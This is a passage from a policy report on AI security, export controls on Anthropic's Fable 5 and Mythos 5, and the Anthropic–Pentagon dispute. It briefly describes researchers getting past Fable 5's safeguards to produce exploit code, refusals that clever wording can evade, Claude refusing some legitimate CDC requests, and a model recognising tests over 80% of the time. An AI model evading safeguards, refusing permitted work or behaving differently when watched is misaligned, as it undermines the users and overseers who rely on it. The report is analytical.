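Threat intelligence is the easiest to share. A company sees attacks on its own systems, while an intelligence agency may know which laboratory a foreign service has chosen to target or which supplier it has already compromised. Such a warning can help more than another layer of defence. But the agency may withhold it to protect its source, and the company may have no employee with the security clearance to receive it.

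Personnel vetting is harder for a company to do alone. The draft standard sorts employees into five tiers of vetting, from basic background checks to interviews with the employee and people who know them. Only employees in the top tier may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for a government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough. An employer can't search classified records for a candidate's contact with foreign spies. In the United States, lying on a government clearance form is also a crime, while an applicant who lies to an employer usually risks losing only the job.

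Counter-intelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, requires legal powers that companies lack. The FBI can get a warrant to watch a suspected spy, trace the people directing them and make an arrest. A company can monitor its computers and dismiss an employee it suspects, who then leaves with whatever they remember.

The state also has long experience with hardened sites. Thiergart and colleagues base their buildings on the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, which have soundproof walls, shielding against stray radio signals and, wherever possible, no windows. A company could build such a room itself, but in their draft the company's own security chief approves the building, so a government inspector would be a useful independent check. No private guard force could hold off a military takeover, which is one of the threats RAND lists.

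Government help does not guarantee security. RAND pointed out that American intelligence agencies believe several foreign intelligence services can penetrate the country's critical infrastructure, even though it has received government advice and support for years.

### The clauses of NSPM-11

Three clauses of the June 2026 memorandum deal with this kind of protection. Each gave the agencies 120 days, which ended on 3 October.

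Under clause 4(c), the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director were to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships can include intelligence, vetting, mock attacks, and security research that companies can't do alone. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* stresses that the partnerships are voluntary. The clause sets no minimum level of security, so a laboratory that declines to join can remain poorly protected.

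The NSA works on these partnerships through its AI security centre. According to Horizon, the centre is part of a larger NSA unit that already helps defence contractors protect their networks. The White House had this arrangement in mind, since clause 4(c) mentions technical support like that given to the defence industry. But an AI laboratory has more reason than a defence contractor to be wary of sharing its weaknesses, because it is protecting products that it also sells to the public and to foreign customers, while a contractor usually protects designs that the government has paid for.

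Clause 5(e) required a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices for the "national security enterprise", the White House's term for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other government bodies with a security role. The baseline therefore applies to the government's own systems, and would reach private laboratories only indirectly, for example through contracts. Clause 5(f) required the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet, and continue to meet, their requirements.

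The clearest public product in this area is the September advisory on distillation, which fits the purpose of clause 4(c), though the agencies may not have written it to meet the deadline. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agencies finished the rest on time, because the documents under 5(e) and 5(f) go to White House officials before publication, those under 5(f) can be classified, and partnerships could exist without either side announcing them. The White House could remove much of this uncertainty, without revealing anything useful to a thief, by stating how many companies have joined and whether the baseline is in force.

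### What protection costs

Strict security slows research. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so even a small change to a program that uses the weights must be tested and signed before a researcher can try it. Experiments elsewhere on the isolated network can move faster. Protecting methods is more disruptive, because ideas spread through conversation. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict rules on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships, reviews of publications and checks when staff leave secure rooms. At level 5, they add living quarters on site and a ban on working remotely with protected methods.

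Compartments also hinder the exchange of ideas that produces new methods. An engineer who can't see how a colleague solved a problem may spend weeks solving it again. At the 2025 workshop, experts who favoured strict measures and those who emphasised these drawbacks generally didn't dispute either the drawbacks or the need for security. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret justified the disruption. That depends partly on how soon rivals will discover the method themselves, since a few weeks' lead hardly justifies moving researchers into guarded housing.

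Foreign staff would bear much of the burden, because American security clearances generally require citizenship and many leading researchers at American laboratories come from abroad. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow an "equivalent verification process" in place of a clearance, so a company could in principle vet foreigners itself. But a company has few ways to check a person's history in another country, so its vetting would be weakest where it matters most. Excluding these researchers also creates a security risk, because some would join rivals, and former employees are one of the routes by which methods leak.

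Relying on the agencies is a further drawback. An agency that vets a laboratory's staff can influence whom the laboratory hires, and can end a researcher's work there by withdrawing a clearance. A company that argues with the government over military uses of its model, as Anthropic has done, might worry about giving officials that power. A developer may also need protection against the same agencies it asks for help. RAND warned that a developer's weights are significantly harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

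### Are the agencies safe custodians?

The case for state help depends on the assumption that intelligence agencies can keep secrets better than companies. The best-known evidence against this is the theft of hacking tools from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the tools in August 2016, and in April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which attackers used a month later in the WannaCry ransomware attack. The public still does not know who the group was or how it got the tools.

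WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. In June 2017 the NotPetya attack, which also used EternalBlue, caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so by its own account two hostile states had used an American tool in attacks around the world. The CIA lost hacking tools too, and WikiLeaks published details of them in March 2017.

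These failures do not show that companies are safer. RAND lists Google and Microsoft, along with the intelligence agencies, as organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Agencies also rarely publicise the thefts they prevent, so outsiders see more of their failures than their successes. But secrecy, clearances and guarded buildings did not protect the NSA's tools, and Soviet spies got into the atomic bomb project despite wartime vetting.

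Hacking tools are small, more like an AI developer's methods than its weights, so a limit on outgoing data would have done little to protect them. Such a limit could slow the theft of a model, from an agency as much as from a company. But the damage from a stolen model would be harder to contain. Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue protected every organisation that installed it, but no developer could issue a patch that removed a thief's copy of a model.

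Developers and agencies should both keep few copies of a model's weights. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as an attack route, and weights on an agency's network would be one more copy to defend. An agency can vet staff, pass on warnings and stage mock attacks without holding the weights, and it can run most tests on the developer's own machines. Some secret work requires a copy on a classified network. In those cases, the agency should meet at least the security level it expects of the developer and be required to tell the developer promptly if it suspects a theft.

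## Secrecy, export control and limits on who may use a model

Good security protects a model from theft, but it doesn't stop the developer from publishing the method behind it or selling access to anyone. American officials have four legal instruments for restricting such publication and sales. None was written for models that customers use over the internet, and some apply to them better than others.

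| Instrument | Trigger | Privately built model or weights | Private research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official's finding that release could damage national security | Only if the government owns, commissioned or controls the information | Same condition |
| Restricted Data | Content about nuclear weapons or materials | Possibly, if the model contains such content | Yes, if it contains such content |
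| Patent secrecy order | A patent application | Not the weights, but perhaps a training method | Only if it discloses the invention in the application |
| Export control | Sending a controlled item abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national | Weights, probably; use over the internet, disputed | Generally not, once published |

### Classification and patent secrecy

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an official who classifies information must be able to describe how its release could damage national security. The government must also own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or otherwise control it. A company that trains a model with its own money, staff and data keeps ownership, so officials cannot simply classify its weights. They can classify a version that the company adapts to secret documents under contract, as well as the results of the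 NSA's benchmark. The order also exempts basic research with no clear link to national security.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to wholly private work. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if one concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Violating an order can lead to up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation.

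The act takes effect only if somebody applies for a patent, so it does not cover an AI developer that keeps its training method as a trade secret or publishes it without applying. Even when a developer applies, officials may have little time to act before the method is published. Google first applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017 and published the paper about three weeks later.

### Nuclear secrets and the Progressive case

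The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret automatically. It defines Restricted Data as data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium, enriched uranium and similar materials, and the use of those materials for energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the government's reading, it is secret even if a private person works it out alone.

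A language model could piece together an accurate and still secret detail of a nuclear bomb from public documents. Under the Atomic Energy Act, its answer would arguably be Restricted Data, and so might the weights that produced it. No court appears to have ruled on this. The act would not cover a model's skill at hacking or biology, so Congress would have to pass a new law to make those abilities classified from the moment they exist.

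The government tested its reading of the act in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. Judge Robert Warren barred publication, reasoning that wrongly banning the article would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

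The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeal court decided whether Congress could make a private citizen's own deductions secret. By suing, the government had also drawn attention to the article and implied that Morland was largely right, which readers would otherwise have had to guess.

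### From controlling weights to controlling access

Export law has been the US government's main legal tool for controlling AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence to send controlled items abroad, including software and technical information. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rules generally exempt published information, such as a paper on a public website, and fundamental research intended for publication, but they may cover an unpublished training method emailed to a colleague abroad. In 2020 China also restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

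The first American controls on AI models applied to weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework covered certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country, and officials would refuse applications by default.

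The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. It did not enforce the rule, but the control on model weights formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign users without a licence, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

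According to Mayer Brown, a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The 18-day suspension of Fable 5, soon after its launch, was therefore also the first use of export control against a named model.

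Officials issued the order through an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

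The letter cited two legal authorities. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets officials require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously justifies banning every foreign customer, including a hospital in Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule worldwide.

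Lawyers also disagreed about whether an American company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on all access to the model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Export law might cover dangerous outputs if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool. Justifying a ban on all access also requires arguing that the safeguards are too weak to stop such outputs.

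Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to export because customers can distil a model from its answers, and finds a close parallel in ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to an AI model one.

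Past practice also suggests that the department lacks power over remote access. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the law to remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if officials already had that power. It is mainly about rented computing power, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that it could affect the treatment of AI models too.

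No court settled the matter. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion withdrew the case once the department had lifted the order. The department can therefore still use the same legal theory against the next model. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary testing scheme.

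### The evidence behind the order

The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

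Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with models on public sale if they had the Amazon report. The government published no assessment to compare it with. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that acted against the model, thought both the original safeguards and the improved ones were extraordinarily strong.

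To end the ban, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The controls covered only two models, but Lutnick wrote in his letter withdrawing them that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

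The Commerce Department has since returned to controlling hardware. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced limits on advanced chips for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Holland & Knight puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule does not require foreigners to get a licence to use an American chatbot.

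### Choosing trusted users

Companies themselves also restrict dangerous functions. In Fable 5, small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of harmful hacking. If a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still can't reach the most dangerous functions. With Mythos 5, the company relies much more on choosing who may use the model.

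Developers limit who may use a model in several ways. Anthropic picks organisations for Glasswing and describes them as trusted partners in defensive work, but that description doesn't explain how it decides whom to trust. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their staff. Identity checks can cover far more people than private invitations can, and they make abuse easier to trace. But they can't show what a verified person intends to do, and a thief may take over a verified account.

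In June the government began helping to decide who could use the models. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. At the end of the month Anthropic was still seeking approval for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. OpenAI gave officials the names of the partners that received GPT-5.6 first. CNA reported that Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Officials may know that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated an applicant, which a developer would probably miss. But they could also favour domestic firms or punish a critic, and an applicant that never learns the criteria couldn't tell whether they had done so.

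Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a common scale for grading methods of bypassing safeguards. The draft grades a method on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The method in the Amazon report would score low on at least the first two criteria, according to Anthropic's account of that report. Developers are poor judges of their own failures, but a public scale would let outsiders dispute a score. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that the government could publish the technical criteria that make a model subject to control and apply them to every developer.

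### The cryptography disputes

The United States spent about 25 years trying to restrict another privately developed technology, encryption. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious research on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers set up a secret code over an open line. In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that presenting such work at international meetings could break the arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented two students' papers himself.

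In 1978 the patent office, acting on the NSA's advice, imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. After protests, officials lifted both orders within months. The NSA then asked researchers to show it their papers voluntarily before publication. Many did, but they were free to ignore its advice.

British intelligence had already shown that secrecy might achieve little. James Ellis of GCHQ had the central idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT independently found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977, only four years after him. Another secret lasted much longer. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974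 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990, around sixteen years later. Nobody could have known in advance how long either method would take to rediscover.

For a time, officials had more success controlling products. In the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion different keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computer time. Foreign customers were therefore using encryption that one person could break, while Americans could use the stronger version.

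Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeal panel agreed by two to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. As in the Progressive and Legion cases, the government then backed down before a higher court could set a binding limit on its powers. It relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never happened.

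The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's less restrictive controls. By January 2000 companies could sell products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption by then, and online shopping depended on it.

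In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using weak, export-grade encryption, because programmers had never removed it. The export restriction was still weakening the security of American users fifteen years after officials gave it up.

### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with cryptography works well for research papers and open-weight models. Foreign researchers can use a published training method just as they could use a published cipher. They can also discover a secret method independently, as the MIT team did with the encryption method GCHQ had kept secret. Copies of open weights, like copies of encryption software, spread beyond the control of the government and the developer.

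A closed model differs from copied software because every request goes through the developer's servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which nobody could have done with an encryption program on millions of home computers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This is a strong objection to controls on copied software, but a closed model's servers are also a chokepoint. They allowed only crude control, since the company could switch the model off but could not sort its users by nationality.

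A few mathematicians could reinvent a cipher with pencil and paper, but building an equivalent to a frontier model takes a vast number of chips and months of training. Withholding a model is therefore more practical than withholding a formula, at least until a rival trains its own.

The constitutional argument is probably also weaker for users of a closed model, because a customer of Fable 5 wants a company to keep providing a service, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his own work. Legion argued that a model's answers are informational material, which another branch of American law protects from sanctions, but no judge ruled on it. If the government forbade a researcher to publish a paper on training, the researcher would have a much better case.

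### Gains and costs

Restricting access does the most good when it keeps a working attack from criminals while defenders repair a known flaw. The attack then needs to stay secret only until users have installed the repair. Withholding a whole model is much less precise, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the reported way around Fable's safeguards consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A filter that reliably blocks this request also blocks a hospital programmer who needs the repair.

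The June order harmed allies in ways that had little to do with the suspected danger. As written, it covered foreigners of every nationality, including staff at UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Foreign banks and utilities also learned that an official in Washington could, without notice, cut off a tool they relied on. Critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Eighteen days could hardly have changed the technical race much, but customers who fear another shutdown have a lasting reason to prefer a model they can run themselves.

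Restrictions also slow independent safety research. Academics can study how an open-weight model works internally, but they usually see only a closed model's answers and may have no access to a restricted one. Rozenshtein points out that controls on weights could exclude foreign researchers at the company who are needed to fix a flaw. The case for accepting this loss is strongest when a model's weights would give an attacker a serious new capability. It is much weaker for research on how models fail, because other developers need those findings to make their own systems safer.

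Secrecy about the government's reasons is the hardest kind to justify. Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it, and outside lawyers could then see that officials had taken a rule about military intelligence in particular countries and applied it to the whole world. Publishing the letter gave attackers no instructions. The department could have released the letter on the first day, kept the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards confidential, and let independent testers check whether other models could do the same.

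## Military control over AI supplied by private companies

The US government's export ban limited which customers Anthropic could serve. In a longer dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has tried to restrict how the military uses its product. Armed forces need equipment that works when a commander orders it to and takes no action without orders. This is hard to guarantee even with equipment they own outright. It is harder with a frontier model, because the company that trained it will probably replace it within months and may object to some of its uses.

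### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described a similar problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of nuclear command. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order, and never to go off without one, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often harm the other. If crews can fire on their own authority, a surprise attack is less likely to prevent a response, but unauthorised use becomes easier.

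The best-known technical safeguard is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. The weapon can't arm or produce a nuclear explosion until its crew enters a code, which they receive only with a valid order. Later versions also disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. The lock helps ensure "never" but makes "always" harder to guarantee, since a locked weapon is useless if an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds the code. British governments judged that risk differently, and their missile submarines can fire without a code from shore.

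Computerised weapons have failed to stop enemy attacks and have also hit friendly forces. CNAS recounts that in 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

A permissive action link can lock a nuclear weapon because the weapon has one dangerous function, and engineers know which parts perform it. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to summarise a supply report and to compile a file on a citizen, so it has no separate part to lock. Developers instead train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are only learned tendencies, so clever wording may get around them, and they may also block legitimate work. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers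 for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency.

The armed forces can still place conventional safeguards around a model. If a missile can't launch until a human enters a code, a mistaken recommendation from the model can't launch it on its own. This safeguard works because the harm happens at an identifiable moment, and the code is required before it. In mass surveillance, the searching and matching are themselves the harm, and the model does them as it reads the data, so requiring human approval afterward wouldn't prevent it.

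Unlike a mechanical lock, an AI model may also behave differently in use than in testing if it can recognise a test. CNAS reports that in some tests of misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in a war, where an enemy also tries to create situations that the testers did not foresee.

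### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed and sets out facts that neither side disputed.

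Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. The limits were in place when the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

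In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. He wanted an "AI-first" force that would have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives people intend. In Feaver's terms, the department would accept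 less assurance about "never" to get capable models sooner.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

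Amodei refused, and on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, and issued a formal determination on 3 March.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but the contract refers to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI kept control of its safety software. After public criticism, the two sides added wording on domestic surveillance in early March. OpenAI therefore obtained terms on the same two subjects as Anthropic, but its terms rely on the law, which gives the company less ground to object if officials conclude that a use is legal. In May the Pentagon admitted eight companies, not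 including Anthropic, to its classified networks.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two to one |
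| Central reasoning | The government punished criticism and had no real evidence of likely sabotage | Restrictions built in through training can count as manipulation, whatever the motive |

The government had first claimed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. By August, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued only that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found this unconvincing, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and was discussing work with Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but said it could not punish a company for its public criticism, or impose such a penalty without first giving the company a chance to respond.

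The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, applied a broader law. It covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority applied this word to training a model to refuse tasks, lawyers explain in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

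The majority had a valid concern even if there is no back door, because a company that can't change a delivered model can still train new restrictions into the next version, and the customer may not discover them until it needs the missing function. However, every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to any supplier that falls out with the department. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description applies equally to the models the Pentagon has bought from Anthropic's competitors.

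Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company, arguing that developers could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

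Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court does not appear to have decided whether to take it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

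### What NSPM-11 requires

While the lawsuits were under way, the White House wrote its side of the argument into policy for all military and intelligence agencies. NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June, has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers or, where that falls short, develop their own.
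- **Assurance:** the AI they use must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for its lawful use.

The definitions of reliability and controllability under assurance are similar to Feaver's two requirements. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Controllability means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

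The same pillar contains the rule that follows most directly from the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend, to disable or degrade it, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This is stricter than forbidding a company to do these things, because the company must be unable to do them. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, whatever it has promised, so to comply fully, an agency would have to run the model where the supplier can't reach it.

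But the government has conceded that Anthropic had no such access to the Claude models it supplied, so this rule alone would not have prevented the dispute. The words "prevent use of" may also cover a contract that forbids certain uses or a model that refuses them. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring read the memorandum broadly, as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

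Section 3 orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, including subcontractors. The memorandum does not define such a pattern. One refusal does not seem to be enough, but stating the same limit in every negotiation might qualify.

Agency heads can waive the termination requirement for up to a year where national security depends on the relationship, such as for testing, sharing intelligence on threats or a critical mission. They must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The NSA might have needed a waiver to keep using Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to exclude its maker.

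Other clauses of the memorandum require a classified annex, a plan for secure computing centres, a test range for national security uses of AI and a reserve of outside experts. Readers disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points to the removal of several layers of review before deployment. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the text but questions whether people will trust this administration to carry it out responsibly.

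### The directive on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use in the field.

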